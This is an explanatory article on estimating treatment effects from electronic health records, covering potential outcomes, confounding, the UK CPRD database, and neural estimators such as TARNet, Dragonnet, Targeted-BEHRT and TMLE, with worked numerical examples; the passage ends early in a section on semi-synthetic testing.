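# Reliability of deep-learning treatment-effect estimates from electronic health records, and the case for reporting relative risk

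## What do these models estimate, and what do the records contain?

An electronic health record is the dated list of diagnoses, prescriptions and measurements that a health service stores about a patient. Clinics keep these records for care and administration, but researchers also use national collections of them to estimate what treatments do. Such a collection shows which of several million patients received a given drug and what happened to them afterwards. Some researchers now use neural networks, which are statistical models with many adjustable weights that learn patterns from the data. They use them because a network can take in a patient's whole medical history, while an older method needs an expert to pick out the relevant variables by hand.

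Estimating a treatment's effect is different from predicting an illness. An ordinary risk model might show that a patient is likely to develop diabetes. *Causal machine learning for predicting treatment outcomes* (Feuerriegel, Frauen and colleagues, 2024) contrasts this with estimating how the patient's risk would change on an antidiabetic drug, which the patient may never take.

The standard way to estimate a treatment's effect is a randomised trial, in which chance decides who gets the treatment. For many questions nobody has run one. *Deep Learning for Causal Inference on Electronic Health Records* (Rao, 2023) gives the usual reasons: it would be unethical to assign people to smoke, some questions attract too few volunteers, and trials are slow and expensive. *Step-by-step causal analysis of EHRs to ground decision-making* (Doutreligne, Struja and colleagues, 2025) points out that diverse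 populations are hard to recruit and that trials are often too small to show whether an effect varies between subgroups. Rao was interested in patients who already have other diseases, and asked, for instance, how far to lower blood pressure in people with diabetes or chronic lung disease, where the right target is still disputed. These are reasons to look for an answer in health records, but they don't show that the records contain one.

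### Potential outcomes

Jerzy Neyman set out the theory behind this work in a 1923 dissertation, and Donald Rubin extended it in the 1970s. Each patient has two potential outcomes, Y(1) with the treatment and Y(0) without it. The effect of the treatment on that patient is Y(1) − Y(0). For an event such as death, Y equals 1 if the event occurs and 0 if it does not.

Hernán and Robins's textbook *Causal Inference* (2024) describes a patient, Zeus, who receives a heart transplant and dies five days later. Suppose that he would have lived without it. Then his outcome is death with the transplant, Y(1) = 1, and survival without it, Y(0) = 0, so the transplant killed him. His doctors see only a death after surgery, and they would have seen the same thing if Zeus had been going to die either way. No test can distinguish these cases, because nobody can both give Zeus the new heart and withhold it.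 Rosenbaum and Rubin (1983), in *The central role of the propensity score in observational studies*, call the estimation of causal effects a missing data problem because one of the two outcomes is missing for every patient. A larger database does not solve this problem, because each added patient is also missing one outcome.

Averages are more tractable, because different people can supply the two halves. The average treatment effect is the mean outcome if everyone in a population received the treatment, minus the mean outcome if no one did:

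Average treatment effect = E[Y(1)] − E[Y(0)]

For a yes-or-no outcome the mean is simply the risk, the share of people who have the event, so the average treatment effect is a risk difference. Dividing the two risks gives the relative risk, also called the risk ratio:

Risk difference = P[Y(1) = 1] − P[Y(0) = 1]

Relative risk = P[Y(1) = 1] / P[Y(0) = 1]

In one of the textbook's examples, 30% of a population would die within five years without treatment and 20% with it. The risk difference is −0.1, or one death avoided for every ten people treated. The relative risk is 0.2/0.3, or about 0.67. Trials have traditionally reported effects on a relative scale.

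The risk difference equals the average of all patients' individual effects. The relative risk describes only the population. It is not an average of individual effects, because the ratio Y(1)/Y(0) has a denominator of zero for any patient who would survive untreated.

Averages can also hide effects on individuals. Hernán and Robins give a table showing whether each of twenty members of Zeus's extended family would die with and without a transplant. Ten would die with it and ten would die without it, so the risk difference is 0 and the relative risk is 1. Yet the transplant would change the outcome for twelve of them, killing six and saving six. Even a very large trial in such a population would find equal risks with and without the transplant, just as it would if the transplant affected no one.

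What researchers call an individual effect sits somewhere between the population average and the unobservable effect on Zeus. Its full name is the conditional average treatment effect, and Hoogland, IntHout and colleagues (2021), in *A tutorial on individualized treatment effect prediction from randomized trials*, define it as

δ(x) = P[Y(1) = 1 | X = x] − P[Y(0) = 1 | X = x]

Here X stands for a patient's recorded characteristics, and the vertical bar means "among patients with". Hoogland and colleagues stress that this is still a property of a group, everyone who shares the characteristics x. If Zeus's twenty relations all had the same recorded characteristics, each of them would have an "individual effect" of zero. When x contains many details, hardly any two patients share them all, so a model has to rely on patients who are merely similar.

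### The assumptions

A database records the treatments patients received and the outcomes that followed. An analyst needs four assumptions to estimate potential outcomes from these data.

Consistency means that a patient's recorded outcome equals the potential outcome under the recorded treatment. It fails when the word "treated" covers several different things. If patients who start a drug at different times, on different doses and for different periods all carry the same label, Y(1) has no definite meaning. Rao's example is body mass index (BMI). Two people can have the same BMI with different combinations of weight and height, and their risks of heart disease may differ, so it is unclear what "the effect of a BMI of 30" would refer to.

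A confounder is a variable that influences both the choice of treatment and the outcome. The assumption of no unmeasured confounding is that, among patients with the same recorded characteristics, treatment is unrelated to the potential outcomes. Feuerriegel and colleagues mention income as a case where this assumption fails, because richer patients tend to have better access to treatment and to stick to it better. If income also improves their health in other ways and is missing from the database, the estimated effect of the drug will include some of the effect of income.

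Overlap, or positivity, requires that every kind of patient has some chance of receiving the treatment and some chance of not receiving it. Rao imagines a study of a new cancer drug that includes people who do not have cancer. No doctor would prescribe the drug to them, so their records can't show what it does, and they make a misleading comparison group for the patients who take it.

Finally, no interference means that one patient's treatment does not affect other patients' outcomes. Contagious disease is the standard exception. A child's risk of measles depends on how many classmates have had the vaccine, so the effect of vaccinating that child also depends on how many classmates are vaccinated.

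With these in hand, an analyst can replace a quantity that nobody sees with one that anybody can count. For the treated half of δ(x), the steps are:

P[Y(1) = 1 | X = x] = P[Y(1) = 1 | treated, X = x] = P[Y = 1 | treated, X = x]

The first equality follows from the assumption of no unmeasured confounding, and the second from consistency. The expression on the right is the share of treated patients with characteristics x who had the event. Overlap ensures that such patients exist, and because there is no interference, the notation needs to include only the patient's own treatment. The same reasoning applies to the untreated half.

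A randomised trial is designed to ensure overlap and prevent confounding at assignment, but health records guarantee neither. Doutreligne and colleagues note that overlap is the only assumption an analyst can test from the data. Whether there is unmeasured confounding, the most worrying problem, therefore remains a matter of judgement, and missing a confounder can make a helpful drug appear harmful.

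### A worked example of confounding

In a hypothetical group of 2,000 patients, half are severely ill and half are mildly ill. Doctors give a drug to most of the severely ill patients and to few of the others.

| Patients | Treated | Deaths | Risk | Untreated | Deaths | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 800 | 160 | 20% | 200 | 50 | 25% |
| Mild | 200 | 8 | 4% | 800 | 40 | 5% |
| All | 1,000 | 168 | 16.8% | 1,000 | 90 | 9.0% |

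In both of the upper rows, treated patients die a fifth less often than untreated ones. The bottom row alone gives a relative risk of 16.8/9.0 = 1.87, which would suggest that the drug nearly doubles the risk of death. The treated group did worse overall because 80% of it was severely ill, against 20% of the untreated group.

To adjust for severity, ask what would have happened if all 2,000 patients had taken the drug. Half would have faced a risk of 20% and half a risk of 4%, which averages to 12%. Had nobody taken it, the risks would have been 25% and 5%, averaging 15%. The adjusted relative risk is 12/15 = 0.80, and the risk difference is a reduction of three percentage points. (This takes for granted that severity is the only confounder. In an invented example one can simply decree that.)

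The crude figure of 1.87 compares people who took the drug with people who did not. The adjusted figure compares the same 2,000 people under two policies, and only the adjusted figure matches the potential-outcomes definition of relative risk.

Doctors treat patients according to how ill they are, and how ill they are also affects what happens next. Epidemiologists call this confounding by indication. Doutreligne and colleagues found a clear case in the records of a Boston intensive care unit, where they compared sepsis patients given the protein albumin along with the usual fluids to those given the usual fluids alone. The albumin patients were already sicker when the comparison began. They averaged 6.9 on a score of organ failure, against 5.7 for the others, and 80% of them were on drugs to raise their blood pressure, against 42%.

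The bias can also make a drug look better than it is. Doctors are less likely to give beta-blockers, a class of blood pressure drug, to patients with chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, which itself raises the risk of heart trouble. An unadjusted comparison with another drug class would therefore favor beta-blockers, because higher-risk patients tend to be in the other group.

Splitting patients into groups works well with one confounder. With twenty yes-or-no confounders there are over a million possible combinations, and most of them will contain nobody. Rosenbaum and Rubin found a way to compress the problem into a single number, the propensity score, which is the probability of receiving the treatment given a patient's recorded characteristics:

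e(x) = P(treated | X = x)

"The Central Role of the Propensity Score in Observational Studies for Causal Effects" proves that among patients with the same propensity score, the treated and untreated have the same distribution of recorded characteristics. So if those characteristics include every confounder, and every patient had some chance of being treated and some chance of not being treated, comparing treated and untreated patients at the same score gives an unbiased estimate of the effect at that score.

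In the example, the score is 0.8 for a severe patient and 0.2 for a mild one. One way to use the score is to weight each patient by the inverse of the probability of the treatment they actually received. The 800 treated severe patients then count 1.25 times each and represent all 1,000 severe patients, while the 200 treated mild patients count five times each and represent all 1,000 mild ones. The weighted deaths among the treated total 160 × 1.25 + 8 × 5 = 240 out of 2,000, which is 12% again. Among the untreated, they total 50 × 5 + 40 × 1.25 = 300 out of 2,000, or 15%.

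Weighting becomes unstable when scores are extreme. A patient who had a 1% chance of treatment and received it counts as a hundred people, so that patient's outcome can shift the estimate substantially. Analysts can instead match patients with similar scores or model the outcome directly. A doubly robust estimator combines a model of treatment with a model of the outcome, and only one of the two models has to be correct, provided that the data include all the confounders.

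That condition applies to every method here. In a trial with two equal arms, the propensity score is 0.5 by design, but in a database the analyst has to estimate it from the recorded data, and the estimated score cannot balance a characteristic that is missing. If severity were missing from the example, every patient would have a score of 0.5, because 1,000 of the 2,000 took the drug. All the weights would then be equal, and the adjusted relative risk would be 1.87, the same as the unadjusted figure.

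### The Clinical Practice Research Datalink

Much of the British work uses the Clinical Practice Research Datalink (CPRD), a government service that collects anonymised records from general practices. General practitioners (GPs) are a good source because over 98% of the UK population is registered with one and they act as gatekeepers to specialist care. The service has existed in some form since 1987. The medicines regulator that runs it, MHRA, put its holdings in March 2026 at over 71 million patients in the press release *Global impact of UK health data resource highlighted in newly published paper*. This total exceeds the country's population because it includes people who have died or moved away, and a person who changes practice can appear twice under different pseudonyms. However, only 32% of practices had signed up by April 2026, and the service's fee income can support coverage of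 at most 35% of the population, according to a minister's written answer in Parallel Parliament's *Medical Records* (2026).

Each record is a list of dated codes. During a consultation, the GP or nurse enters codes for symptoms, diagnoses, measurements such as blood pressure, and habits such as smoking. *Data Resource Profile* (Herrett, Gallagher and colleagues, 2015) describes the Read system, a hierarchy of more than 96,000 such codes. The National Health Service (NHS) has since been moving to another vocabulary, SNOMED CT. Software automatically logs each prescription's product, quantity and dosage instructions, and laboratories commonly send their results electronically. The doctor's free-text notes stay at the practice because they might identify the patient.

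Each research team compiles its own list of the codes that count as a disease such as heart failure, because there is no official list. Two studies of the same disease in the same database may therefore count different patients as having it.

For patients in England, the NHS can link these records to others by matching NHS number, date of birth, sex and postcode. *Linking primary care data from Clinical Practice Research Datalink to secondary care* (Chan, Barnett and colleagues, 2026) lists the available sources, which include hospital admissions and outpatient visits, death registrations, cancer registries and measures of neighbourhood deprivation. Hospitals and death registries use a third coding system, ICD-10. The links matter for research on treatment effects because a stroke or heart attack usually leads to a hospital admission, and GP staff have to type the details into the practice's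 record by hand. CPRD consists of two databases, GOLD and Aurum, which draw on different practice software. By the end of 2024, about 7.9 million research-quality records in GOLD and 34.2 million in Aurum were eligible for linkage to hospital admissions.

GOLD, the older of the two databases and the one Rao used, has lost most of its English practices as they moved to other software. Sanchez-Santos, Axson and colleagues (2025), in *Data Resource Profile Update*, counted 118 contributing in April 2018 and seven in January 2024. Most of GOLD's current patients live in Scotland or Wales, where CPRD offers no linkage. This does not affect Rao's study, whose data stop in September 2015, but repeating it on recent patients would probably require Aurum.

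According to Herrett and colleagues, the database rarely or never records social support, household size, medicines bought over the counter or drugs prescribed in hospital. Someone who buys aspirin at a supermarket therefore looks the same in the data as someone who takes none. The record also shows that a GP issued a prescription, but not whether the patient collected it or took the tablets, so the "treatment" in these studies is strictly the prescription. Prisoners, some private patients and many homeless people are missing from the database.

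Missing diagnoses are harder to detect than missing measurements. Researchers running a study ask every participant the same questions and record both yes and no answers, whereas a GP records what comes up. An analyst can see that a blood pressure reading is missing, though CPRD warns that such gaps follow patterns, because staff may record smoking or BMI only when it bears on a patient's condition. When a patient has no code for heart failure, however, researchers have to assume that the patient doesn't have it. That is often correct, but the patient may never have seen a doctor about it, the GP may have typed the diagnosis as free text, or a hospital letter may have been scanned into the file without anyone coding it. Herrett and colleagues conclude that the codes present tend to be reliable, but that the codes as a whole may miss a fair number of true cases, and more for some diseases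 than for others.

When an uncoded disease is a confounder, adjustment removes only part of the confounding. Suppose that half of the severe patients in the example, among both the treated and the untreated, never received a code for their severity. The analyst counts them as mild, so the "mild" group now has 1,500 members. In that group, 14.7% of the treated die and 7.2% of the untreated, because most of the hidden severe cases took the drug. Adjusting for severity as coded gives an overall risk of 16.0% with the drug and 11.7% without it. The relative risk is 1.37, so the drug still appears to increase deaths, although it actually prevents a fifth of them.

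## How does a neural network turn a patient's record into a treatment effect?

Adjusting for severity in the worked example took four numbers: the risk of death for severe and for mild patients, with the drug and without it. A neural network replaces that small table with a function Q(t, x), which gives a predicted risk for any treatment t and any set of recorded characteristics x, including combinations that hardly any patients share. The analyst applies the function to every patient twice, once as if treated and once as if untreated, and divides one average by the other:

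Relative risk = average of Q(1, x) / average of Q(0, x)

A network can predict deaths well and still estimate this ratio badly. In the example, severity changes the untreated risk by 20 percentage points, while the drug changes the risk by at most five. A network could therefore capture severity very well, largely ignore the drug, and still score highly as a predictor. This problem is the starting point of *Adapting Neural Networks for the Estimation of Treatment Effects* (Shi, Blei and Veitch, 2019), which argues that research on neural networks has concentrated on predictive performance, whereas a causal study needs a good estimate of the effect, and that the two goals can require different designs.

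### TARNet

One simple design adds the treatment to the patient's characteristics as an extra input to the network. If there are hundreds of characteristics, the treatment may end up with almost no influence on the prediction. Another design trains one network on treated patients and a second on untreated patients. This keeps the treatment's influence, but each network learns from only part of the data, even though many of the same factors affect the risk of death in both groups.

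Shalit, Johansson and Sontag (2016), in *Estimating individual treatment effect*, proposed a compromise called TARNet, for Treatment-Agnostic Representation Network. Its first layers convert the characteristics x into a list of numbers, Φ(x), which they call the representation. The network then splits into two branches, or heads. One head, h₁, predicts the outcome with the treatment, and the other, h₀, predicts the outcome without it. Leaving aside a penalty on large weights and an adjustment for unequal group sizes, training minimises

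(1/n) Σ L(hₜ(Φ(x)), y)

where the sum runs over n patients, t is the treatment each one received and y is what happened. L is the loss, a measure of how wrong a prediction was. For a yes-or-no outcome the usual choice is cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the actual result. If the network predicts a 20% risk of death, the loss is 1.61 if the patient dies and 0.22 if the patient survives. Training consists of many small changes to the network's weights, each of which lowers the average loss a little.

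Each patient's record contains only one potential outcome, so each patient can train only one head, along with the shared layers. Zeus had the transplant and died, so his record would change h₁ and the shared layers but not h₀. *Generalization Bounds and Representation Learning for Estimation of Potential Outcomes* (2020) notes that sharing a representation across all patients may help most when the treatment's effect is a simpler function of the characteristics than the outcomes are. That is plausible for many drugs. Many things determine who dies of heart disease, for example, but perhaps only a few determine how much a tablet helps. A July 2026 paper, *Representation Learning for Semiparametric Causal Mediation Analysis under No Essential Heterogeneity*, still uses TARNet with the same one-head-per-patient rule.

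Each head trains on only one group of patients but must also make predictions for the other. If mostly rich patients took a drug, h₁ has little data for predicting how poor patients would fare on it. Shalit and colleagues describe the task as predicting outcomes in a "topsy-turvy" world, where the patients are the same but every doctor makes the opposite choice. They prove an upper limit on the error in the estimated individual effects. The limit depends on the network's error in predicting the outcomes that did occur, plus a term for how much the treated and untreated groups differ in the representation. In a randomised trial, the groups have the same distribution, so that term is zero.

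Counterfactual regression builds on this result by adding the distance between the groups to the loss, which pushes the network towards representations in which the groups look alike. TARNet is the version without that penalty. For both versions, the proof assumes overlap and no unmeasured confounding, which Shalit and colleagues together call strong ignorability.

### Dragonnet

Shi and colleagues added a third head to TARNet and named the result Dragonnet, after a dragon with three heads. The new head predicts the treatment. Its output is the propensity score, g(x), and the loss becomes

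(1/n) Σ [ (Q(t, x) − y)² + α × cross-entropy(g(x), t) ]

The number α sets how much the network's errors about treatment count against its errors about the outcome.

The network predicts the treatment, even though it is already in the record, because Rosenbaum and Rubin proved that adjusting for the propensity score is enough to remove confounding by the recorded characteristics. Suppose that a family history of stroke raises a patient's risk but doesn't affect who gets the drug. It will be equally common in both groups, so ignoring it introduces no bias. For the purpose of adjustment it is noise, and Shi and colleagues argue that the network should discard it, even if the outcome predictions get worse. They make the propensity head a single linear step, so that the shared layers have to carry the information about treatment.

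The propensity task has a second benefit. A network that predicts only outcomes may drop a confounder that strongly affects the doctor's choice but only slightly affects the outcome. *Evaluating Uplift Modeling under Structural Biases* (2026) describes the propensity task as forcing the shared layer to keep such information. It also found that networks like Dragonnet tracked average effects better than individual ones, as one would expect of a design that deliberately gives up some detail about individual outcomes.

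Shi and colleagues caution that when outcomes vary widely and the sample is small, the discarded characteristics can be worth keeping, because they explain some of the variation and so make the estimate less erratic.

### BEHRT: a record as a sequence

One dataset that Shalit and colleagues used to test TARNet has 25 columns describing 747 children and their mothers. A GP's record has no fixed columns. One patient may have three entries and another several hundred, at irregular intervals over decades. An early diabetes diagnosis may be relevant to a heart attack 20 years later. An analyst can convert such a record into columns ("diabetes: yes or no"), but this loses the order and timing of events and requires someone to choose which columns to include.

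Rao was joint first author of *BEHRT* (2020), which instead adapted a language model to medical records. The name, short for Bidirectional EHR (electronic health record) Transformer, is a play on BERT, a network that Google built for text. *Deep Bayesian Gaussian processes for uncertainty estimation in electronic health records* spells out the analogy, in which diagnoses and prescriptions are words, visits are sentences and the patient's whole history is a document. One special marker opens the record and another separates each visit from the next.

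The network first converts each coded event into a vector, a list of numbers that it learns during training. It adds this vector to others that represent the patient's age at the time and the visit's position in the sequence. The original version used only diagnoses as events. Targeted-BEHRT also uses prescriptions and blood pressure readings, and gives each event a calendar year. An event might consist of the code for type 2 diabetes, an age in months, the year 2001 and visit number three.

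Calendar year matters because medical practice changes. In the blood pressure study that Targeted-BEHRT was built for, the average first prescription was in 1996 for diuretics and in 2002 for angiotensin receptor blockers, a newer class of drug. If doctors also became better at finding cancer over those years, the newer drug would look worse even if it caused no more cancer than diuretics. In Rao's thesis, BEHRT associated painkillers with heart failure less strongly in later decades. Rao links this to a shift in prescribing from anti-inflammatory drugs, which can harm the heart, to opioids.

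The vectors then pass through several layers of self-attention, the central operation of a Transformer. For each event, the network calculates how relevant every other event in the record is, and replaces the event's vector with a mixture of all the vectors, weighted by relevance. A code for breathlessness can therefore end up with different vectors in a patient with heart failure and a patient with asthma. After the last layer, the opening marker's vector serves as a summary of the whole record.

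BEHRT learns in two phases. During pre-training, it fills in hidden events, much as BERT fills in missing words, using only the records themselves. Researchers then fine-tune the network on a particular task, such as predicting the next diagnosis. *Extending BEHRT to UK Biobank* (2026), which rebuilt the network for a British research cohort, kept both phases. Neither phase estimates what a treatment does. BEHRT can supply the representation Φ(x), but researchers still have to add the heads.

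### Targeted-BEHRT

*Targeted-BEHRT* (Rao, Mamouei and colleagues, 2022) includes a case study of whether some classes of blood pressure drug cause more cancer than others. It covered 516,365 patients in CPRD whose first prescription for a blood pressure drug came before 2009, grouped by drug class. The largest group, with 186,709 patients, started on ACE inhibitors. "Treated" and "untreated" here mean starting on one class rather than another. This is a fairer comparison than drug against no drug because everyone in the study had some reason to be on blood pressure treatment.

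Pre-training used a much larger group, 6,777,845 CPRD patients aged at least 16 at registration, whose practices allowed linkage to hospital and death records. The researchers reduced the various coding systems to 1,471 diagnosis codes and 426 medication codes, keeping a few diagnoses they could not translate. They sorted systolic blood pressure into 16 bands, so readings of 143 and 145 count as the same event. The network was trained to predict the original events in records where some had been hidden and others replaced with random ones. The random replacements never included a blood pressure drug or a cancer diagnosis, because those codes define the treatment and the outcome.

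For the causal study, the network receives each patient's record only up to a random point between 6 and 12 months before the first prescription. Without this gap, it might predict the treatment from traces of the prescribing decision or from entries with slightly wrong dates. But the gap can also exclude confounders, a drawback the paper doesn't discuss. The reading or complaint that led the GP to prescribe one drug rather than another often comes in the last few weeks before the prescription. If it is also related to the patient's risk of cancer, the network is missing a confounder that was in the record. Follow-up ran from the prescription until a cancer diagnosis or for five years.

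Three facts about each patient have no place in the sequence: sex, region and smoking status. The network gives them vectors too and attaches these to the vectors for the events, so that self-attention can combine, say, smoking with a later lung diagnosis. Four kinds of output come from the finished representation:

- a propensity head with one hidden layer, which predicts the drug class;
- two outcome heads with two hidden layers each, which predict the risk of cancer under each class;
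- a head that fills in hidden events;
- a variational autoencoder that fills in hidden values of sex, region and smoking.

A variational autoencoder consists of two networks. The encoder compresses its input into a probability distribution over a short list of numbers, and the decoder is trained to rebuild the input from a random draw from that distribution. A penalty keeps the distribution close to a simple standard one, which makes the encoder less likely to memorise individual cases. In Targeted-BEHRT, the Transformer acts as the encoder. Rao and colleagues cite CEVAE, an earlier causal network that used an autoencoder, as a reason for using one. Their autoencoder rebuilds three recorded variables and is not designed to recover unrecorded confounders.

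All the parts train together on one loss:

Total = outcome loss + propensity loss + δ × (hidden-event loss + autoencoder loss)

The first two terms are Dragonnet's, and both use cross-entropy because cancer either occurs or does not. The number δ sets the weight of the two fill-in tasks. Before this joint training, the network trains on the fill-in tasks alone for five more passes through the study patients' records.

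The fill-in tasks reward a representation that retains the whole record, which is in tension with the purpose of Dragonnet's propensity head, to make the representation discard whatever has no bearing on treatment. Rao and colleagues justify the fill-in tasks by saying they expect a network that has learned the general structure of medical histories to pick up confounders better and to generalise better. Only about 7% of the patients developed cancer, so the outcomes alone give a large network little to learn from, whereas every event in every record can serve as a fill-in exercise. Whether the gain outweighs the loss has to be tested, and in their simulations each addition reduced the error.

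The network's main advantage over older methods is that it can use more of the patient's record. The statistical models in the same paper adjusted for 33 disease groups and four groups of medication that experts had chosen in advance. A network given nearly 1,900 codes and their dates may find a confounder that the experts left out, or several codes that together stand in for it. For example, BEHRT can infer a patient's sex from the rest of the record. But this works only for confounders that are reflected in the codes, and the histories are short. The average number of visits per patient ranged from four to seven across the five drug groups.

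Rao and colleagues divided the patients into five folds. They trained the network on four and made predictions for the fifth, rotating until every patient had a prediction from a network that had not trained on that patient. They dropped anyone whose propensity score was above 0.97 or below 0.03, because nearly all patients at each extreme received the same drug. This caps the inverse weights at about 33, but the result describes only the patients who remain. For those patients, the network produces a propensity score and two predicted risks. Averaging each risk across patients and dividing one average by the other would give a relative risk, but Targeted-BEHRT corrects the predicted risks first.

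### Double robustness and the correction step

The correction uses the network's own mistakes. If the outcome head predicts a risk of 10% for a group of treated patients and 13% of them have the event, its predictions for similar patients are probably too low as well. The propensity score shows how many patients each of these mistakes should stand for. In symbols, the corrected risk with treatment is the average over all patients of

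Q(1, x) + (t / g(x)) × (y − Q(1, x))

For untreated patients, t is 0, so the second part of the formula drops out and leaves their predicted risk. For treated patients, the formula adds the prediction error divided by their propensity score.

In the worked example of 2,000 patients, suppose the outcome head ignores severity. It predicts a 16.8% risk of death for everyone with the drug and 9.0% for everyone without it, which gives the misleading relative risk of 1.87. Suppose also that the propensity head correctly estimates that severe patients had an 80% chance of treatment and mild patients 20%.

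| Treated patients | Number | Deaths | Predicted deaths | Error | Weight | Weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 800 | 160 | 134.4 | +25.6 | 1.25 | +32 |
| Mild | 200 | 8 | 33.6 | −25.6 | 5 | −128 |

The weighted errors add up to −96. Averaged over 2,000 patients, that is −4.8 percentage points, which lowers the estimate from 16.8% to 12.0%, the true risk if everyone took the drug. The same calculation for the untreated raises the estimate by 6.0 points, from 9.0% to 15.0%. Dividing 12.0% by 15.0% gives the correct relative risk, 0.80.

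The estimate is also right when the propensity head is wrong but the outcome head is correct. Suppose the outcome head correctly predicts a 20% risk of death for severe patients on the drug and 4% for mild ones. It then predicts 160 deaths among the 800 treated severe patients and 8 among the 200 treated mild ones, which match the deaths that occurred. There are no errors to weight, so the wrong weights don't affect the estimate. This is why the estimator is called doubly robust. In practice neither head will be exactly right, but the error that remains after the correction is roughly the product of the two models' errors, so two fairly good models can give a very good estimate. As Shi and colleagues explain, the estimate can approach the truth quickly as data accumulate, even when both models improve slowly.

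Simply adding up weighted errors is, like any inverse weighting, unstable when propensity scores are extreme. In Shi and colleagues' experiments this version did consistently worse than no correction at all. Targeted maximum likelihood estimation, or TMLE, reaches the same goal by a steadier route. It shifts each patient's predicted risk by an amount that depends on the propensity score, and then averages the new predictions in the ordinary way:

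New Q(1, x) = Q(1, x) + ε / g(x)

The number ε (epsilon) is the same for every patient, and the analyst chooses the value that makes the weighted errors cancel out. In the example it is −0.01536. The predicted risk with the drug moves from 16.8% to 14.9% for a severe patient and to 9.1% for a mild one, and these average 12.0%. (With yes-or-no outcomes, analysts usually make the shift on a logarithmic scale that keeps every risk between 0 and 1.)

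The true risks for those two intermediate figures are 20% and 4%, so the correction has moved the severe patients' prediction further from the truth. TMLE corrects the average but does not guarantee that the individual predictions behind it become more accurate.

The cross-validated version, CV-TMLE, applies the correction only to patients outside the training data. A large network can nearly memorise the outcomes of its training patients, and its errors on them would then be too small to reveal its flaws. Using a simplification by the statistician Jonathan Levy, Rao and colleagues pooled the predictions from all five folds and estimated ε once, which saves computing time and is mathematically equivalent to the original procedure. Dragonnet instead uses targeted regularisation, which trains ε together with the rest of the network.

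None of this helps with a missing confounder. If the example's records omit severity, a propensity score of 0.5 for everyone and predicted risks of 16.8% with treatment and 9.0% without are correct given the recorded data. Treated patients then have 168 expected deaths and 168 actual ones, so the correction is zero and the relative risk stays at 1.87. Double robustness protects against poor modelling only when the necessary data are available. Rao and colleagues say the most fundamental limitation of their work is that health records may not capture all the confounders.

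### Designs from 2025 and 2026

Later researchers have kept the Transformer but changed how they estimate treatment effects from it. *Dialysis Risk Prediction and Treatment Effect Estimation for AKI patients* (Pande, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes the model most similar to Targeted-BEHRT. The study included 81,401 American patients with acute kidney injury, of whom 1.1% progressed to dialysis or end-stage kidney disease within two years of a 90-day observation period. The network has a propensity head and two treatment-specific outcome heads, as in Dragonnet, plus a general head that predicts dialysis regardless of treatment. The four heads can be trained together, but in the main setting only the general head is trained.

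Pande and colleagues estimate a drug's effect by deleting its code from a patient's history, or inserting it, leaving everything else unchanged, and comparing the predicted risks. This makes it easy to test dozens of drugs with one network, but the method depends on the rest of the history containing the reasons for the prescription. If it doesn't, the drug's code also indicates how ill the patient is, and inserting it makes the patient look sicker. This may explain why inserting loop diuretics, which doctors give to patients retaining fluid, raised the predicted risk of dialysis. Pande and colleagues point to the severity of these patients' illness. Creatinine, a standard blood measure of kidney function, was available for only 4.1% of the patients, although another such measure was available for most.

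Generative models simulate how a patient's record might continue. *TWICE* (Lyu, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained a Transformer on the intensive care records of 127,332 patients in Massachusetts to predict each event from the ones before it, as a chatbot's underlying model predicts the next word. From a patient's record so far, the model generates 50 possible continuations, and the share in which the patient goes on a ventilator is the predicted risk of ventilation. To estimate a treatment effect, the researchers add a drug order to the record before generating the continuations. Statisticians call this kind of simulation g-computation, and it can in principle handle treatments that change from hour to hour.

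Lyu and colleagues state the assumption that the record captures why each treatment was given. Doctors start vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure, when a patient's pressure is dangerously low. A model that lacks the full reason for the order may learn that low readings follow it, and forecast a fall in pressure. Lyu and colleagues tested for this error by writing a drug with the opposite effect into the records. The model's forecasts reproduced known side effects and hardly changed in response to an inert drug. But for the measurement that a treatment was meant to correct, the opposite drug shifted the forecast in the same direction as the right one.

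A smaller model of the same type gave similar results. Sainsbury, Dong and Karwath (2026), in *FlatASCEND*, inserted drugs into hospital records and compared ten simulated effects with established pharmacology. Four went in the right direction for the right reason, two matched when doctors use the drug, and four were wrong. Inserting insulin, which lowers blood sugar, raised the model's forecast of blood sugar. Scrambling the patient's earlier history left that result about the same but halved the effect of steroids, which do raise blood sugar. The insulin result therefore looks like a general association between insulin and high sugar in the training data, unrelated to the particular patient's state. Sainsbury and colleagues conclude that the model learned associations without separating correlation from causation.

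Causal foundation models train only on artificial patients. In *Foundation Models for Causal Inference via Prior-Data Fitted Networks*, Ma, Frauen and colleagues (2025) generate huge numbers of artificial datasets from random systems of equations. They can calculate both potential outcomes for every artificial patient from these equations, so they can train a Transformer on the true effects, which no real database contains. Without further training, the network can then take an entire new dataset as input and return estimated effects for the patients in it, with a measure of uncertainty.

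This solves the problem of missing potential outcomes during training, but applying the network to real data still requires an assumption about confounding. Ma and colleagues offer three options. The usual one is to assume no unmeasured confounding. The other two allow a hidden confounder between treatment and outcome but require different assumptions. Front-door adjustment requires a measured intermediate step through which the treatment acts, and that step must be free of hidden confounding. The instrumental-variable approach requires a variable that influences the treatment and affects the outcome only through the treatment. A doctor's usual preference for one drug is a common candidate, but it fails if doctors with that preference also differ in the rest of the care they give.

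Ma and colleagues criticise a rival model, Do-PFN, because it is trained on many kinds of causal system with no indication of which assumption holds. Two systems with different treatment effects can produce exactly the same data, and when that happens the network's estimate may never settle on the true effect, however many patients the dataset contains. Ma and colleagues instead require the analyst to choose the assumption and justify it from knowledge of the subject.

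*A Foundation Model for Policy In-Context Longitudinal Causal Effect Estimation* (Chen, Gan and colleagues, 2026) extends the approach to treatment over time. Last year's tablets affect this year's blood pressure, which in turn affects this year's prescription, so an analyst can neither ignore blood pressure nor adjust for it in the usual way. Chen and colleagues train their model on simulated patients, whose outcomes they can generate under any treatment plan, including plans that respond to changes in the patient's condition. On real data the model requires sequential ignorability, which means that at every decision, the choice of treatment must be unrelated to the potential outcomes among patients with the same recorded history up to that point. A GP who raises a dose because a patient looks unwell, but doesn't record that, violates the assumption at that visit, and there are many such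 visits over several years of treatment.

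## Are neural estimators more accurate than simpler statistical methods?

Researchers can't tell which method is most accurate on real records because the true treatment effect is unknown. To compare methods, they use semi-synthetic data, which keeps real patients' histories and prescriptions but replaces the real outcome with a simulated one. Because researchers write the formula for the outcome, they can calculate what would have happened to every patient under either treatment, and therefore the true relative risk. Rao and colleagues tested Targeted-BEHRT this way before applying it to real cancer diagnoses.

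### The simulated outcomes

The patients came from the CPRD cohort of 516,365 people starting a blood pressure drug. Besides the large ACE inhibitor group, 150,098 started on beta-blockers, 128,597 on calcium channel blockers, 28,991 on diuretics and 21,970 on angiotensin receptor blockers. Each test compared two of these classes. To create confounding, the researchers looked for a characteristic that was more common in one group than the other.

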